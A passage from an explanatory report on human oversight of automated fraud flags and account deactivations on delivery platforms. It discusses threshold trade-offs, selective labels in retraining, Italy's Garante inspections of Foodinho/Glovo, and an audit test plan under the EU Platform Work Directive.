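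The same fault may affect other rules. If the software uses phone locations to calculate pay for waiting at restaurants, couriers may have lost some of that pay without any flag or block.

Reversing individual decisions may not undo the harm caused by a discriminatory rule. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, the court in Palermo that found Foodinho's excellence score discriminatory also ordered the company to adopt a plan for removing the effects. For a rider like Marta, whose low score led to fewer shifts and then another low score, such a plan would start with the shifts she never had a chance to book.

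### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

To confirm the cause, developers can run the rule twice on the data from Davide's delivery, changing only how it treats the margin of error. If the flag disappears the second time, they have found the fault in the software. But the first reviewer also confirmed the flag without opening the support chat. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which people and an AI both label conversations, and recommends looking for causes in both the people and the AI when quality falls. In Davide's case, both the rule and the review process need fixing, and the fix for the review process could be as simple as showing reviewers the chat on the same screen as the map.

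| Repair | When it fits | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A stored fact is wrong | Move a shopping centre to its real place on the map | Decisions based on the old data stay in force |
| Rule | The software ignores something relevant | Allow for the phone's margin of error | Dishonest workers exploit the change |
| Threshold | The score is useful but the cut-off is in the wrong place | Require a higher score before raising a flag | The software misses more fraud |
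| Model | The software has learned a wrong pattern | Retrain it on independently checked cases | New mistakes in cases it used to get right |
| Message | The decision is right but the notice is wrong | Write a separate message for accidents | The platform rewords a notice when the decision itself was wrong |
| Withdrawal | The system is unlawful, or nobody can make it reliable | Switch off the check and use another method | Nothing takes over its useful work |

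Subtracting the margin of error from the distance would stop the rule from flagging Davide. But the rule would then almost never flag a courier whose phone always reports a margin of 500 m, and some people would discover this. When the margin is large, the app could ask for a photo of the door instead.

### Changing a threshold

Many systems give each worker a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold means the system flags workers only on stronger evidence. Suppose a platform has 20,000 workers, of whom 1%, or 200, commit fraud in a year. At the current threshold, the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the 19,800 honest workers. At a higher threshold, it would catch 80% and wrongly flag 0.5%.

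| | Current flag | Stricter flag |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest workers flagged | 180 | 160 |
| Dishonest workers missed | 20 | 40 |
| Honest workers flagged | 396 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 62% |

The software currently flags only 2% of honest workers, but most of its flags are wrong because honest workers outnumber dishonest ones 99 to 1. The stricter flag would wrongly flag 297 fewer honest workers and miss 20 more dishonest ones. The current flag is better only if missing one dishonest worker does more harm than wrongly flagging about 15 honest ones (297 ÷ 20).

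Mathematics cannot settle whether that is so. Suppose each missed fraudster costs the platform €600 and each wrong flag costs an honest worker €150 in lost pay. Moving to the stricter flag would cost the platform €12,000 and save workers €44,550. If the platform doesn't compensate wrongly flagged workers, it has a financial reason to keep the current flag, and workers have a larger financial reason to prefer the stricter one. If the flag is for suspected assaults, though, many people would accept more than 15 wrong flags to catch one more attacker, provided somebody examined each case quickly.

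Choosing the threshold is therefore a policy decision about who should bear the harm from mistakes. The fraud team should supply the figures but not decide alone, because colleagues judge it mainly by the fraud it catches. Senior management should decide after consulting workers' representatives, and record how many wrong flags it has accepted and why.

If the current and stricter thresholds apply to the same score, the current one produces 317 flags that the stricter one would not, and only 20 of them, about one in 16, are right. As a compromise, the platform could consider a block when the score passes the higher threshold. For scores between the two, a reviewer could check the records while the worker keeps earning.

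The percentages in such a calculation are estimates. If the 0.5% comes from a test in which the software flagged five of 1,000 honest workers, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.2%. On this platform, that would mean about 40 to 230 wrong flags a year.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested AI models that choose an answer from a list and give a confidence level. In each test, a confidence threshold was supposed to guarantee a certain accuracy among the answers the model gave without human help. Thresholds based on a single best estimate failed to do so in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that left a statistical safety margin succeeded in all of them.

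Thresholds set in one language also often failed in others. One that Brom set on English text to guarantee 95% accuracy for one of the models reached that level in only 8 of 51 other language settings. The tests involved classifying text, so the figures don't apply directly to fraud flags. But a platform that sets a threshold using data from Milan should check it again before using it in Palermo.

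### The dangers of retraining on overrides

If the software has learned a wrong pattern from past data, developers may want to retrain it on reviewers' decisions. Overrides contain useful information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who used a risk score to decide which calls to a child maltreatment hotline to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

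But reviewers also confirm wrong flags, and retraining teaches the software to repeat these mistakes. Take the 576 flags from the current threshold, and suppose reviewers overturn two-thirds of the 396 wrong ones and 5% of the 180 right ones:

| | Reviewers confirm | Reviewers overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest workers | 171 | 9 |
| Honest workers | 132 | 264 |

The records now contain 303 cases of "confirmed fraud", of which 132, or 44%, involve honest workers. A new model that matched every reviewer decision would get a perfect score when tested against those decisions, but it would still flag those 132 people for fraud because it would have learned to predict what reviewers decide rather than to detect fraud.

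Successful appeals remove some of these wrong labels, but mostly those of workers who are likely to appeal. Wrong flags against couriers who struggle to read the app's language may stay in the data as fraud. The model may then treat something these couriers share, such as working late in a certain district, as a sign of fraud.

Nobody reviewed the 20 dishonest workers whom the software never flagged, so they are either missing from the training data or recorded as honest. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because past decisions determine which cases have a known answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned for trial.

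The usual correction is to give extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. One difficulty is that a platform may never have reviewed a courier with a low score, in which case it has no such cases to give extra weight to.

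The true answer can be unknown for flagged cases too. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes how fraud teams commonly train the next model on people the software has classed as fraudsters, treating them as proven cases although nobody has verified them. If a platform with a reply deadline like Foodinho's used closed accounts as training examples of fraud, those examples would include every rider who was too ill to answer in time.

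The software's decisions can also change how people behave or perform. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated an initially unbiased recommendation system whose decisions affected how likely its predicted outcomes were. As the system retrained on those outcomes, its errors grew and then levelled off, leaving its predictions too high for one group and too low for the other. On a delivery app, software that predicts a rider will be slow might offer that rider only orders from slow restaurants. The rider's times would then get worse, and retraining would seem to confirm the prediction.

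### Getting better answers to learn from

One remedy is to investigate some cases that the software classifies as harmless. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied this for insurers, which usually investigate only the most suspicious claims and so don't find out whether the others are fraudulent. In simulations, always choosing the most suspicious claims could prevent a model from ever learning the true pattern of fraud.

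Choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to their predicted risk, appeared to avoid this. A claim with a predicted risk of 60% would be 30 times as likely to be investigated as one with a risk of 2%, but the second could still be chosen.

The sample should be weighted because fraud is rare. In the example above, only 20 of the 19,424 unflagged workers are dishonest, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them. A platform could draw most of its sample from workers who scored just below the threshold and the rest from the other unflagged workers. It should not block anyone during these checks.

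The second remedy is to have new reviewers decide the cases again. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that fraud investigators can disagree about the same case, and that investigators who search for fraud themselves each bring their own bias to the cases they select. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* describes a system in which the first reviewer labels a conversation without seeing the AI's label. If the two labels differ, a stronger reviewer sees both and decides, and other experts check a sample of those decisions.

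That design saves senior reviewers' time, but it treats any answer the software and the first reviewer agree on as final. If both make the same mistake, that mistake goes into the training data. A platform should therefore also send some of the agreed cases to a senior reviewer, without showing the earlier answers.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes training software partly on experts' decisions in cases where the experts are consistent with each other. This worked best in most of the paper's simulations but failed when the experts shared a bias. Platform reviewers could easily share a bias if they have all had the same training and see the same fraud label.

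Differences between reviewers can also be useful. If a platform assigns cases at random, a lenient reviewer will restore some accounts that a strict one would have closed, and the platform can see how those workers behave afterwards. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods for learning from such differences, but describes some of the assumptions needed for an exact answer as too strong. Random assignment requires almost no extra resources, though, and also makes comparisons between reviewers fairer.

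Developers should use the log's reason codes to avoid counting discretionary exceptions as false alarms. They should also set aside some independently checked cases for testing and keep them out of the training data.

Retraining may not be the best repair. Brom compared ways of keeping a model reliable when the cases it receives change over time. A system that decided when to retrain the model missed the study's preset goal. Where the changes made the model less accurate, rechecking the threshold every period kept the promised accuracy more often. This result is exploratory, but it supports trying threshold checks, which take less work, before retraining.

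### Testing, announcing and releasing the repair

Developers should first run the repaired version on the platform's set of old cases. This set should include both Davide's delivery and cases that weren't used to design the repair. Otherwise, the test will only show that the repair works for the cases it was based on.

The test also needs cases that the old version did not flag, and the random audits supply them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medicine has long had the same problem of missing cases. Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be misleading if only the patients whom doctors sent for further examination have a confirmed diagnosis.

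The directive requires platforms to inform workers and their representatives before introducing changes that affect working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance. If employees have no representatives to consult about a substantial change, platforms must inform them directly and in writing.

Moving the threshold in the example above would change the number of honest workers flagged by a factor of four. That seems substantial, but a platform might argue that moving a threshold is not a substantial change. Adams-Prassl's proposal would avoid this argument by requiring consultation on any change to a system or its configuration that can be expected to affect working conditions.

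The notice about the fault that affected Davide should say that the software misread some phone locations between March 2026 and March 2027, that the platform has rechecked the cases, and whom to contact. It does not have to reveal the exact distance that triggers a flag. Representatives should also receive the number of people affected, the compensation paid and the test results.

The platform can then release the new version to a small, random share of workers and compare them with the rest. A small first stage will reveal crashes and other obvious failures, but will probably miss rare mistakes. With the stricter flag, 1,000 workers would produce about five wrong flags in a year, or 0.2 in a fortnight, so the platform would learn almost nothing from two weeks without one. The tests on past cases have to find those mistakes. During the trial, nobody should lose access because of the new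 version until a person has checked that it worked properly.

After the full release, someone has to check whether the fault comes back. How long this takes depends on how common the fault was. If it used to cause five wrong closures a month, a month without any is good evidence that the repair worked. If it caused one a month, three months without any would still happen by chance about 5% of the time, even if the repair had failed. Davide's case should stay in the test set permanently, because a later update may bring the old rule back. The platform should also watch for the opposite problem, such as a rise in missing meals in areas where phone location data is inaccurate.

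### Foodinho's facial-recognition check

Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, repaired a faulty system and returned it to use in stages. It began testing facial recognition on riders in November 2020 and stopped using it in July 2022, after bugs in the app produced false "failed" results that could block riders without cause. Stopping was right, because each new check could have locked out another honest rider.

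The company told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali how it brought the check back in 2023:

| Date | Share of active riders |
|---|---|
| Early February | 3.28% |
| 20 February | 18.33% |
| 27 February | 15.55% |
| 13 March | 32.61% |
| 27 March (planned) | 100% |

During the test, the app asked each of these riders for a selfie once a day, and the company looked for errors in the process. By September 2023, the company was using the check throughout Italy again.

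Starting with about 3% of riders was sensible, since a remaining bug would have affected far fewer people. The planned return to full use is harder to defend, because on 16 March, three days after extending the test to a third of riders, Foodinho already had a date for including everyone. A better plan would have postponed the next stage until the software met a condition, such as two weeks without a single false failure.

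Foodinho also failed to keep its impact assessment up to date. Data protection law requires a company to assess the risks of such a system in this document before using it. Under its own terms, the October 2020 assessment was due for an update after three months, but the company updated it only in February 2024, 19 months after the suspension. The authority objected that Foodinho should have promptly reconsidered the remaining risks to riders once it knew about the bugs. Under the directive, platforms must now also seek the views of workers and their representatives during these assessments.

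A thorough update might have revealed the more serious problem that the facial recognition check would be unlawful even with its bugs fixed. In November 2024 the authority banned Foodinho from processing riders' biometric data and gave it 30 days to delete what it held. The authority found that Italian law did not allow the use of facial recognition to stop riders from lending out their accounts. It added that a rider could pass the check and then hand the phone to someone else, and that the company had managed without the check for more than seven months.

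### When to stop a system, and who decides

A platform should stop a system at once if the system has no legal basis, or if it is harming people and nobody can tell its right decisions from its wrong ones. It should also stop a system that performs no better than chance or keeps making the same mistake after several repairs. In other cases, a smaller step may be enough. For example, the platform could stop a fraud flag from triggering blocks but still show it to reviewers.

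Stopping the system can also do harm. Without the fraud flag in the threshold example, up to 180 dishonest workers could carry on undetected, and honest couriers may lose work to people using several accounts. The platform therefore needs a substitute, such as random video calls to check identity documents, and should prepare it before an emergency.

The directive requires platforms to modify or discontinue faulty systems where appropriate, but it doesn't specify who in the company should decide. Pausing a system should be easier than restarting it. A senior reviewer on duty should be able to pause a rule that is wrongly blocking people, at any hour. A named manager outside the fraud and product teams should then confirm or lift the pause within a day. Restarting should require test results, an updated impact assessment and the views of workers' representatives, and senior management should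 sign the decision.

This works only if the local company controls its software. In March 2023 Foodinho said it had asked its Spanish parent to remove two reasons for deactivation from the Italian system. Both stayed in the system until the end of February 2024, more than 11 months later. A platform that depends on a parent company or an outside supplier for its software should have a contract that lets it switch off any function in its own country the same day.

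## What regulators and auditors check

Most checks on human oversight compare what a platform says it does with what its systems have recorded. Italy's data protection authority has twice checked Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, in this way.

### Who may check, and with what powers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives data protection authorities the main role. "As far as data-protection matters are concerned", they enforce Articles 7 to 11, which include the rules on transparency, oversight and review. Whenever they ask, platforms must give them a detailed description of their automated systems and the results of the evaluation due every two years. Under the GDPR, these authorities can also enter a company's premises and examine its equipment.

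Article 24 caps fines at the GDPR's higher limit, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a group with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €400 million. The whole group's turnover can count, which matters for Foodinho because the German company Delivery Hero bought Glovo in 2022 (Eurofound, 2024).

The limit to "data-protection matters" may cause disputes. Whether a person decided to close an account clearly concerns personal data, but checking if a scoring rule treats older riders worse also involves equal treatment at work, which may be another authority's job. The directive requires the authorities to cooperate and share what they learn from inspections.

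Labour inspectorates usually deal with employment status, working hours and safety. Platforms must tell the competent authorities how many people work through them, on what terms and through which intermediaries, and generally update this information every six months. They must also provide average hours and income on request. An inspectorate can use these figures to choose which platforms to visit, but not to check whether anyone reads a blocked rider's reply. The directive also tells governments to provide technical expertise in algorithmic management, but only for work on employment status. An inspector assessing a fraud rule may therefore need to borrow an expert from the data protection authority.

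In Italy, companies that break the new platform work decree face fines of €3,000 to €10,000, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026). The fine can reach €60,000 if the breach affects at least 50 workers and concerns a matter such as pay or dismissal. Assuming a reviewer costs €40,000 a year, the highest fine would pay for one and a half reviewers for a year, while a platform of Foodinho's size might need 12. Fines on this scale give a platform much less reason to hire reviewers than the GDPR's higher maximum fine does.

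Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, warned in September 2026 that it and the labour inspectorate could both punish the same conduct. According to Key4biz, the Garante asked for a clause to merge or coordinate the penalties. Platforms may also argue that, because of the overlap, each authority should leave the matter to the other.

Courts can order a platform to disclose any relevant evidence in its control, and workers' representatives can take part in cases on workers' behalf. But a disclosure order is useless if the data no longer exist, as four riders in Milan found when Foodinho said it had deleted its shift records. An inspector or lawyer should therefore start by asking the platform in writing to preserve its logs.

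The experts who assist workers' representatives depend on the documents that the platform must give the representatives, including the data protection impact assessment, because they have no search powers of their own. An outside auditor whom the platform hires sees whatever the contract allows.

### The first Foodinho case

The Italian authority's inspectors first visited Foodinho in July 2019. The Spanish authority might have claimed the case because Glovo's parent company is Spanish, but in November 2019 it agreed that the Italians should handle it. The Italian authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021.

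Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the authority's English summary, lists the breaches. Foodinho had not told riders that software scored them and used the scores to decide who could book slots first. It gave riders no proper way to ask for human intervention or contest the results, either for the excellence score or for Jarvis, the program that assigned orders. It had not assessed the risks of its platform for riders' data. Its official register of data processing kept no history of changes, so an inspector could not tell what it had contained earlier.

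The authority ordered Foodinho to check regularly that its algorithms' results were fair and accurate. The company also had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings, and to check for such uses again whenever it changed how the algorithm used the ratings.

Foodinho challenged the order in court, and a Milan judge annulled it in April 2022. Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023. The order then became final, because Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court.

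The next inspections therefore took place while the first order had no legal force. That may partly explain why the company had changed so little, but some of its practices had become worse. During the first case, it kept riders' routes for ten months and recordings of phone calls for three months. When the inspectors returned, it kept recordings for 36 months and had detailed route maps going back to October 2018.

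### How the inspectors worked the second time

The second case began with press reports about the message that Glovo's system sent to Sebastian Galassi after his death. Inspectors spent six days at Foodinho between December 2022 and July 2023. A special unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, made the first visits on the authority's behalf.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali did much of its checking at Foodinho by asking employees to log in and watching the screen. It describes how an operations manager opened the live map, clicked on a courier's number and reached that courier's documents and past deliveries. The same login showed the phone numbers and positions of couriers in other countries. An operations analyst then counted 6,369 accounts that Foodinho had deactivated in Italy in 2022 and 53,861 that it had blocked.

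Inspectors can find problems in a live session that a company's written answers would not reveal. When inspectors opened the courier app in July 2023, the link to the privacy notice did not work. The company said that the page had failed to load since 20 July because of a mistake during a move to new software. A copy of the notice requested by post would not have shown this fault.

The inspectors also examined the data that the app exchanged with the company's servers, and then the database tables behind it. They took away database exports and an extract from staff chats. The company supplied its training slides in a written reply. The authority could then compare these records with what the company had said:

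| What Foodinho said | What the authority found |
|---|---|
| It never deactivated accounts because riders declined work | A file of disconnections in which staff had entered "reassignments" as the reason |
| Giving up an order did not affect a rider's chances of getting work | Training slides on removing a rider's guaranteed status in a slot if the rider gave up every order |
| Outside call centres only signed up riders and helped them during deliveries | Many deactivations by call-centre staff |
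| It tracked riders' location only while they were making deliveries | Location data that the app also collected in the background and, until August 2023, even when it was not open |

"Reassignment" was Glovo's word for refusing an order or giving it up after accepting it. Italian law forbids platforms to exclude riders or reduce their work for doing either. Staff might have picked the code in the file by mistake, but they had instructions in the slides, which also noted that the rule could vary by city. Foodinho replied that removing the guarantee protected customers and did not reduce anyone's work. The authority saw this reply as confirmation, because a rider who loses a guaranteed slot also loses the orders that come with it.

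Call-centre staff closed those accounts, but the authority found no evidence that Foodinho had instructed the call centres on how to do so before February 2024. Anyone who checked only whether a human had made the decision would have counted these cases as successful human oversight.

### Why the company's expert report failed

Foodinho's main evidence of human involvement was a report by an expert it had hired. The report counted changes to existing scores instead of examining how riders got those scores, and it left out deactivations with no employee's email address attached.

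The report also cited the modest number of deactivations as a sign that people had handled them. It counted 3,768 between 1 March and 20 December 2022, or about 13 a day. The inspectors' figure for the whole year works out at more than 17 a day, 37% higher. The authority added that staff also had to deal with almost 150 blocks a day.

The difference between 13 and 17 deactivations matters little in itself, since at 20 minutes each, 17 take less than six hours and one person could review them in a day. The blocks would add about 49 hours of work a day if each needed the same attention, though many only required someone to check a new document. The more basic problem is that a light workload shows only that staff had time to review the cases, not that they reviewed them.

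The experts' report gave the average number of new riders' documents that staff approved in a given time and concluded that a person could work at that speed. The average hid peaks in the detailed data that were well above the speed the experts themselves considered humanly possible.

Suppose one employee's login is used to close 160 accounts in an eight-hour day. An average of one every three minutes sounds plausible, but if 120 of the closures happen between 9.00 and 9.02, nobody read those files during those two minutes. The employee might have read them the day before and entered the decisions together, so an auditor has reason to ask for the record of which files the employee opened, and when.

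A better report would have sampled deactivations at random from the complete log, including those not linked to any employee. It would have described what the employee read in each case and given the share of flags that employees rejected. The authority also noted that Foodinho had supplied no information on how it handled riders' objections to customer ratings or on the outcomes of those objections.

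The expert's work did help the authority in one way, because the data the expert had used included the file with "reassignments" among the reasons.

### Defence, orders and aftermath

Foodinho argued that the Italian authority had no jurisdiction because the platform belonged to its Spanish parent. The authority answered that Foodinho signed the contracts with riders in Italy and that its agreement with the parent made it responsible for the riders' data. Foodinho also called the case a "photocopy" of the first one, but the second case covered a later period and new subjects, including facial recognition and deactivations. Foodinho had listed many of the differences itself.

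Foodinho's best legal argument was that the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. The authority did not dispute this, but objected that Foodinho had not arranged the safeguards the exception requires, such as human intervention. The company also said that standard messages were inevitable because it had signed up 120,857 couriers since 2016. That justifies using templates, but not sending the same one in every situation.

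In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million, or about €137 for each of the 36,545 riders active in 2022. It held the earlier order against the company but gave it credit for being willing to make some changes. At the assumed cost of €40,000 a year per reviewer, the fine would have paid for 12 reviewers for more than ten years.

The orders that came with the fine included:

- arranging human intervention within 60 days, with trained staff who could disregard the software's output
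- starting regular checks of the algorithms' accuracy within 60 days and finishing them within another 90
- stopping the practice of excluding riders or reducing their work because they declined orders
- checking every six months which staff could see Italian riders' data across borders

The second of these largely repeated the 2021 order. Foodinho had 90 days to report what it had done. There seems to be no public record of an appeal against the 2024 decision. The company has since dropped the excellence score but has published no accuracy check of the program that assigns orders.

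In September 2026, QuiFinanza's *Glovo, una sentenza stabilisce che l'attesa va retribuita* reported that a Turin court had ordered Glovo to take back a rider it had dismissed in 2025. The accusation that led to the dismissal was generated by the platform's algorithm, not a person, according to La Notizia's *Il rider va pagato anche quando aspetta fuori dal negozio*. The court found the dismissal unfounded, ordered Glovo to employ the rider full-time and held that waiting for an order outside a restaurant is paid work.

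Prosecutors in Milan are investigating Foodinho for labour exploitation, and a court-appointed administrator has been overseeing the company. La Notizia reports that the prosecutors rejected Foodinho's proposed remedies because more than 30% of working time would remain unpaid. The prosecutors also want the company to employ its riders, who numbered 26,000 in June 2026. In September a judge still had to decide whether the court's control would continue.

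Both data protection cases took about 23 months from the first inspection to the decision. An authority can change a system for tens of thousands of people, but it is too slow to help someone who needs their account back this week. The Turin court gave one rider a job and back pay but did not change the software for everyone else.

### A test plan

The plan below lists checks for the directive's main duties. An inspector with legal powers can use all of it, and a platform can use it to prepare for an inspection.

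| Duty | Document to request | Data to extract | Test | Passes if | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the systems (Article 9) | The description given to workers' representatives | Parameters and reason codes in use | Match the two lists | Every main parameter and ground for a decision is in the description | Staff use a ground that no document mentions |
| Assess the risks to data (Article 8) | All versions of the impact assessment | Dates of software changes and faults | Compare the dates | An update follows each serious change | The latest version is older than a known fault |
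| Keep out banned data (Article 7) | List of data collected | Data that a test phone sends while its user is off duty | Look for location data and private messages | The app sends neither | The map still shows the phone |
| Have a person decide on blocks and deactivations (Article 10) | Review procedure and staff rota | Every change of account status in three months | Sort by who made the change, then by minute | A reviewer opened the evidence before each decision | Changes with no reviewer, or dozens in a minute |
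| Give reviewers training, authority and protection (Article 10) | Training slides, targets and bonus rules | Overrides, and reviewers' later pay and transfers | Ask a reviewer to restore a test account | It works at once, without approval | Reviewers who often override soon leave |
| Evaluate the effects every two years (Article 10) | Latest evaluation and the representatives' comments | The sample and the full log | Repeat the calculation and re-decide some cases | The results agree, allowing for chance | The platform cannot find the sampled cases |
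| Give written reasons on time (Article 11) | Message templates | Messages sent, with times | Compare each message with the decision | The right reasons arrive by the day the decision takes effect | One text serves many different reasons |
| Answer requests for review (Article 11) | Complaints procedure | All requests, including open ones | Count the days from receipt | A reasoned reply arrives within 14 days | The count starts when staff register the request |
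| Put mistakes right (Article 11) | Compensation rules | Account status, job offers and payments | Follow the worker after the correction | Work and pay resume in time | The account is open but gets no offers |
| Prevent repetition (Articles 10 and 11) | Record of repairs | Cases from before and after each repair | Run the old cases on the new version | The fault has gone | New complaints describe the same fault |

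The directive allows no margin for a few late replies, so one reply on day 16 is a breach. The regulator's response should still depend on how many replies were late and why. If five replies out of 500 were late and staff can explain each one, a written warning is probably enough. If 200 were late, the platform doesn't have enough reviewers.

Inspectors should extract the data before discussing the results with managers, and interview people who use the system every day. In a Milan case over missing shift data, the judge questioned Foodinho's general manager, who had taken over in September 2025. According to LaPresse, he did not know whether riders who failed to check in within ten minutes lost the whole hour of work, which a shift supervisor would probably have known.

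### Tracing ten decisions from flag to remedy

Each test in the table covers a single duty, so a platform can pass them all while some workers' problems go unaddressed because no department deals with them. To find such failures, an inspector can follow ten cases from beginning to end. A sensible sample would be four deactivations, three blocks and three decisions the platform reversed after a complaint, all drawn at random from the log.

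For each case, the inspector should:

1. Run the rule again on the stored data and see whether it produces the same flag.
2. Check which documents the reviewer opened, and when.
3. Ask the reviewer to explain the decision using the file.
4. Obtain the message that the system actually sent, since the template may be different.
5. Phone the worker and ask what arrived and what happened next.
6. Check the bank payment, the worker's score and the job offers after any correction.

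Regulators and auditors should check records from different systems where possible. Suppose a courier's file shows that a reviewer restored her account on 4 May and that the platform paid her €180 for lost work. The bank record confirms the payment. But the program that assigns orders keeps its own list of risky accounts, and nobody removed her from it. She therefore received no offers until 9 May, even though the reviewer, the payments team and the complaints team had all done their jobs.

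Ten cases are enough to find common faults, but not to measure how often they occur. If one decision in five has a serious fault, ten random cases will include at least one 89% of the time, but if the fault affects one decision in 50, that falls to 18%. When a fault turns up, the inspector can search the complete log for other instances of it.

### Comparing stated and recorded reasons

Platforms must tell workers' representatives on what grounds they restrict or close accounts. An inspector can compare these grounds with the reason codes in the log. Suppose a platform has declared eight grounds, but its log of 6,000 deactivations contains 11 codes plus "other". If the three extra codes account for 180 deactivations, the platform made 3% of its deactivations on grounds it had not declared. If another 700 are under "other", the inspector should read a random sample of those.

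Foodinho could have checked its statement about reassignments in a few minutes by counting the entries for each reason. It had also denied using "bad rating" as a reason in Italy, but the authority found it in the records. The two written lists of reasons Foodinho gave the authority did not match.

A count of zero would not have settled the matter, since staff can close an account for one reason and record another. The inspector should also look at what happens to workers. If riders who decline many orders lose their accounts three times as often as other riders in the same city who work similar hours, the platform has to explain why, whatever reasons staff recorded.

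Third, auditors can compare the reasons in the log with the messages sent to workers. If the log contains 11 different reasons but nearly all of the 6,000 workers received the same sentence about breaching the terms and conditions, most of them were never told why they lost their accounts.

### What outsiders can establish

Workers and their organisations can do some of this checking without an inspector's powers. The GDPR lets workers obtain a copy of their data. The directive adds free tools for transferring the data they generate through their work, including ratings. It also lets them have the platform send that data directly to someone else, such as a union.

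The Oxford study of Uber's pay used drivers' data that Worker Info Exchange helped to collect, and it needed nothing from Uber beyond answers to the data requests. But such files cover only the drivers who ask for them, and they could not show why the software set a particular price.

Data requests are less useful for judging human review. If 40 couriers pool their files and find that the platform blocked each of them at exactly 2 a.m. on different nights, software on a timer probably did it. But a message that arrives one second after a block proves little, because the system may send it automatically after an employee decides, as happened in the Galassi case. Outsiders usually cannot see which documents the employee opened.

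Researchers can also study the app itself by installing it on a test phone, sending the phone's internet traffic through a computer and recording what the app transmits. Reversing.works, a group that investigates apps this way, has examined Glovo's courier app. In July 2023 the Italian authority received a report about the same app from a sender it does not name, and inspectors visited Foodinho's office less than three weeks later.

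They confirmed that the app sent riders' data to three outside services. While preparing its answers, Foodinho found that old code it thought it had stopped using might still have been sending data to Google, and that a setting that shared riders' precise location with a marketing service had been permanently on. An outside check can therefore reveal things the company doesn't know.

However, traffic from a phone does not show what happens on the company's servers. For example, an outsider who found the fixed rating of 4.5 in the traffic could reasonably suspect a secret score. By comparing several riders' phones, the outsider could see that everybody had the same number, but only someone with access to the database could establish that the rating was a leftover with no effect on riders in Italy. Similarly, an outsider can see that an app collects location data in the background but not whether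 anyone at the company looks at it.

Outside investigations are most useful for showing an authority where to look. A union that brings 40 files with the same unexplained code gives inspectors a much better start than a general complaint about the algorithm.

### Trade secrets

Platforms that keep their systems secret, as Uber did, can have genuine reasons. For example, if couriers knew that a fraud flag required a distance of more than 100 metres, a dishonest one would stop at 90 metres to avoid being flagged.

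Courts have sought a compromise between disclosure and secrecy, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in Uber's case. In 2023, a Palermo court ordered Foodinho to inform unions about its automated systems, except for the parts covered by industrial or commercial secrecy. The weakness of such an exemption is that the company first decides what is secret, and the union cannot judge that claim without seeing the information.

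The EU's Court of Justice ruled on trade secrets in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract (Dun & Bradstreet Austria, C-203/22). It held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. The directive similarly lets national courts order the disclosure of confidential evidence and requires them to have ways of protecting it. Because this provision mentions only courts, a platform might argue that a labour inspectorate cannot order such disclosure. Data protection authorities can rely on their own powers under the GDPR.

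Most of the test plan requires no trade secrets. A competitor would gain little from knowing how many reviewers a platform has, when they made their decisions, what share of flags they rejected and what messages they sent. Where the details of a rule matter, an expert bound by confidentiality can examine them at the platform's office. The expert can also enter invented riders into a copy of the system, change one fact at a time and observe the results, without reading any code. A platform that claims its staffing figures are trade secrets is more likely to be hiding a shortage of staff than protecting a real secret.

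### Auditors whom the platform pays

A platform that hires an auditor can influence the result without asking for anything improper, because it chooses the audit's question, period and data, and may decide whether to publish the findings. An auditor who hopes to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient. Paid audits can still be useful, because authorities will never have enough staff to inspect every platform regularly.

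An agreement between the platform and the workers' representatives can remove some of these problems. The representatives could choose the auditor from a list of qualified candidates, with the platform paying a fixed fee in advance. The auditor should extract the data directly from the complete log and send the report to the representatives and management at the same time. Appointing each auditor for a single term of, say, four years would also help, because the auditor would not be seeking renewal.

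These rules would not protect against an honest mistake, so the report should include the exact search that produced its data. Foodinho's expert handed over the search, and the authority found the gap from a single line of it.
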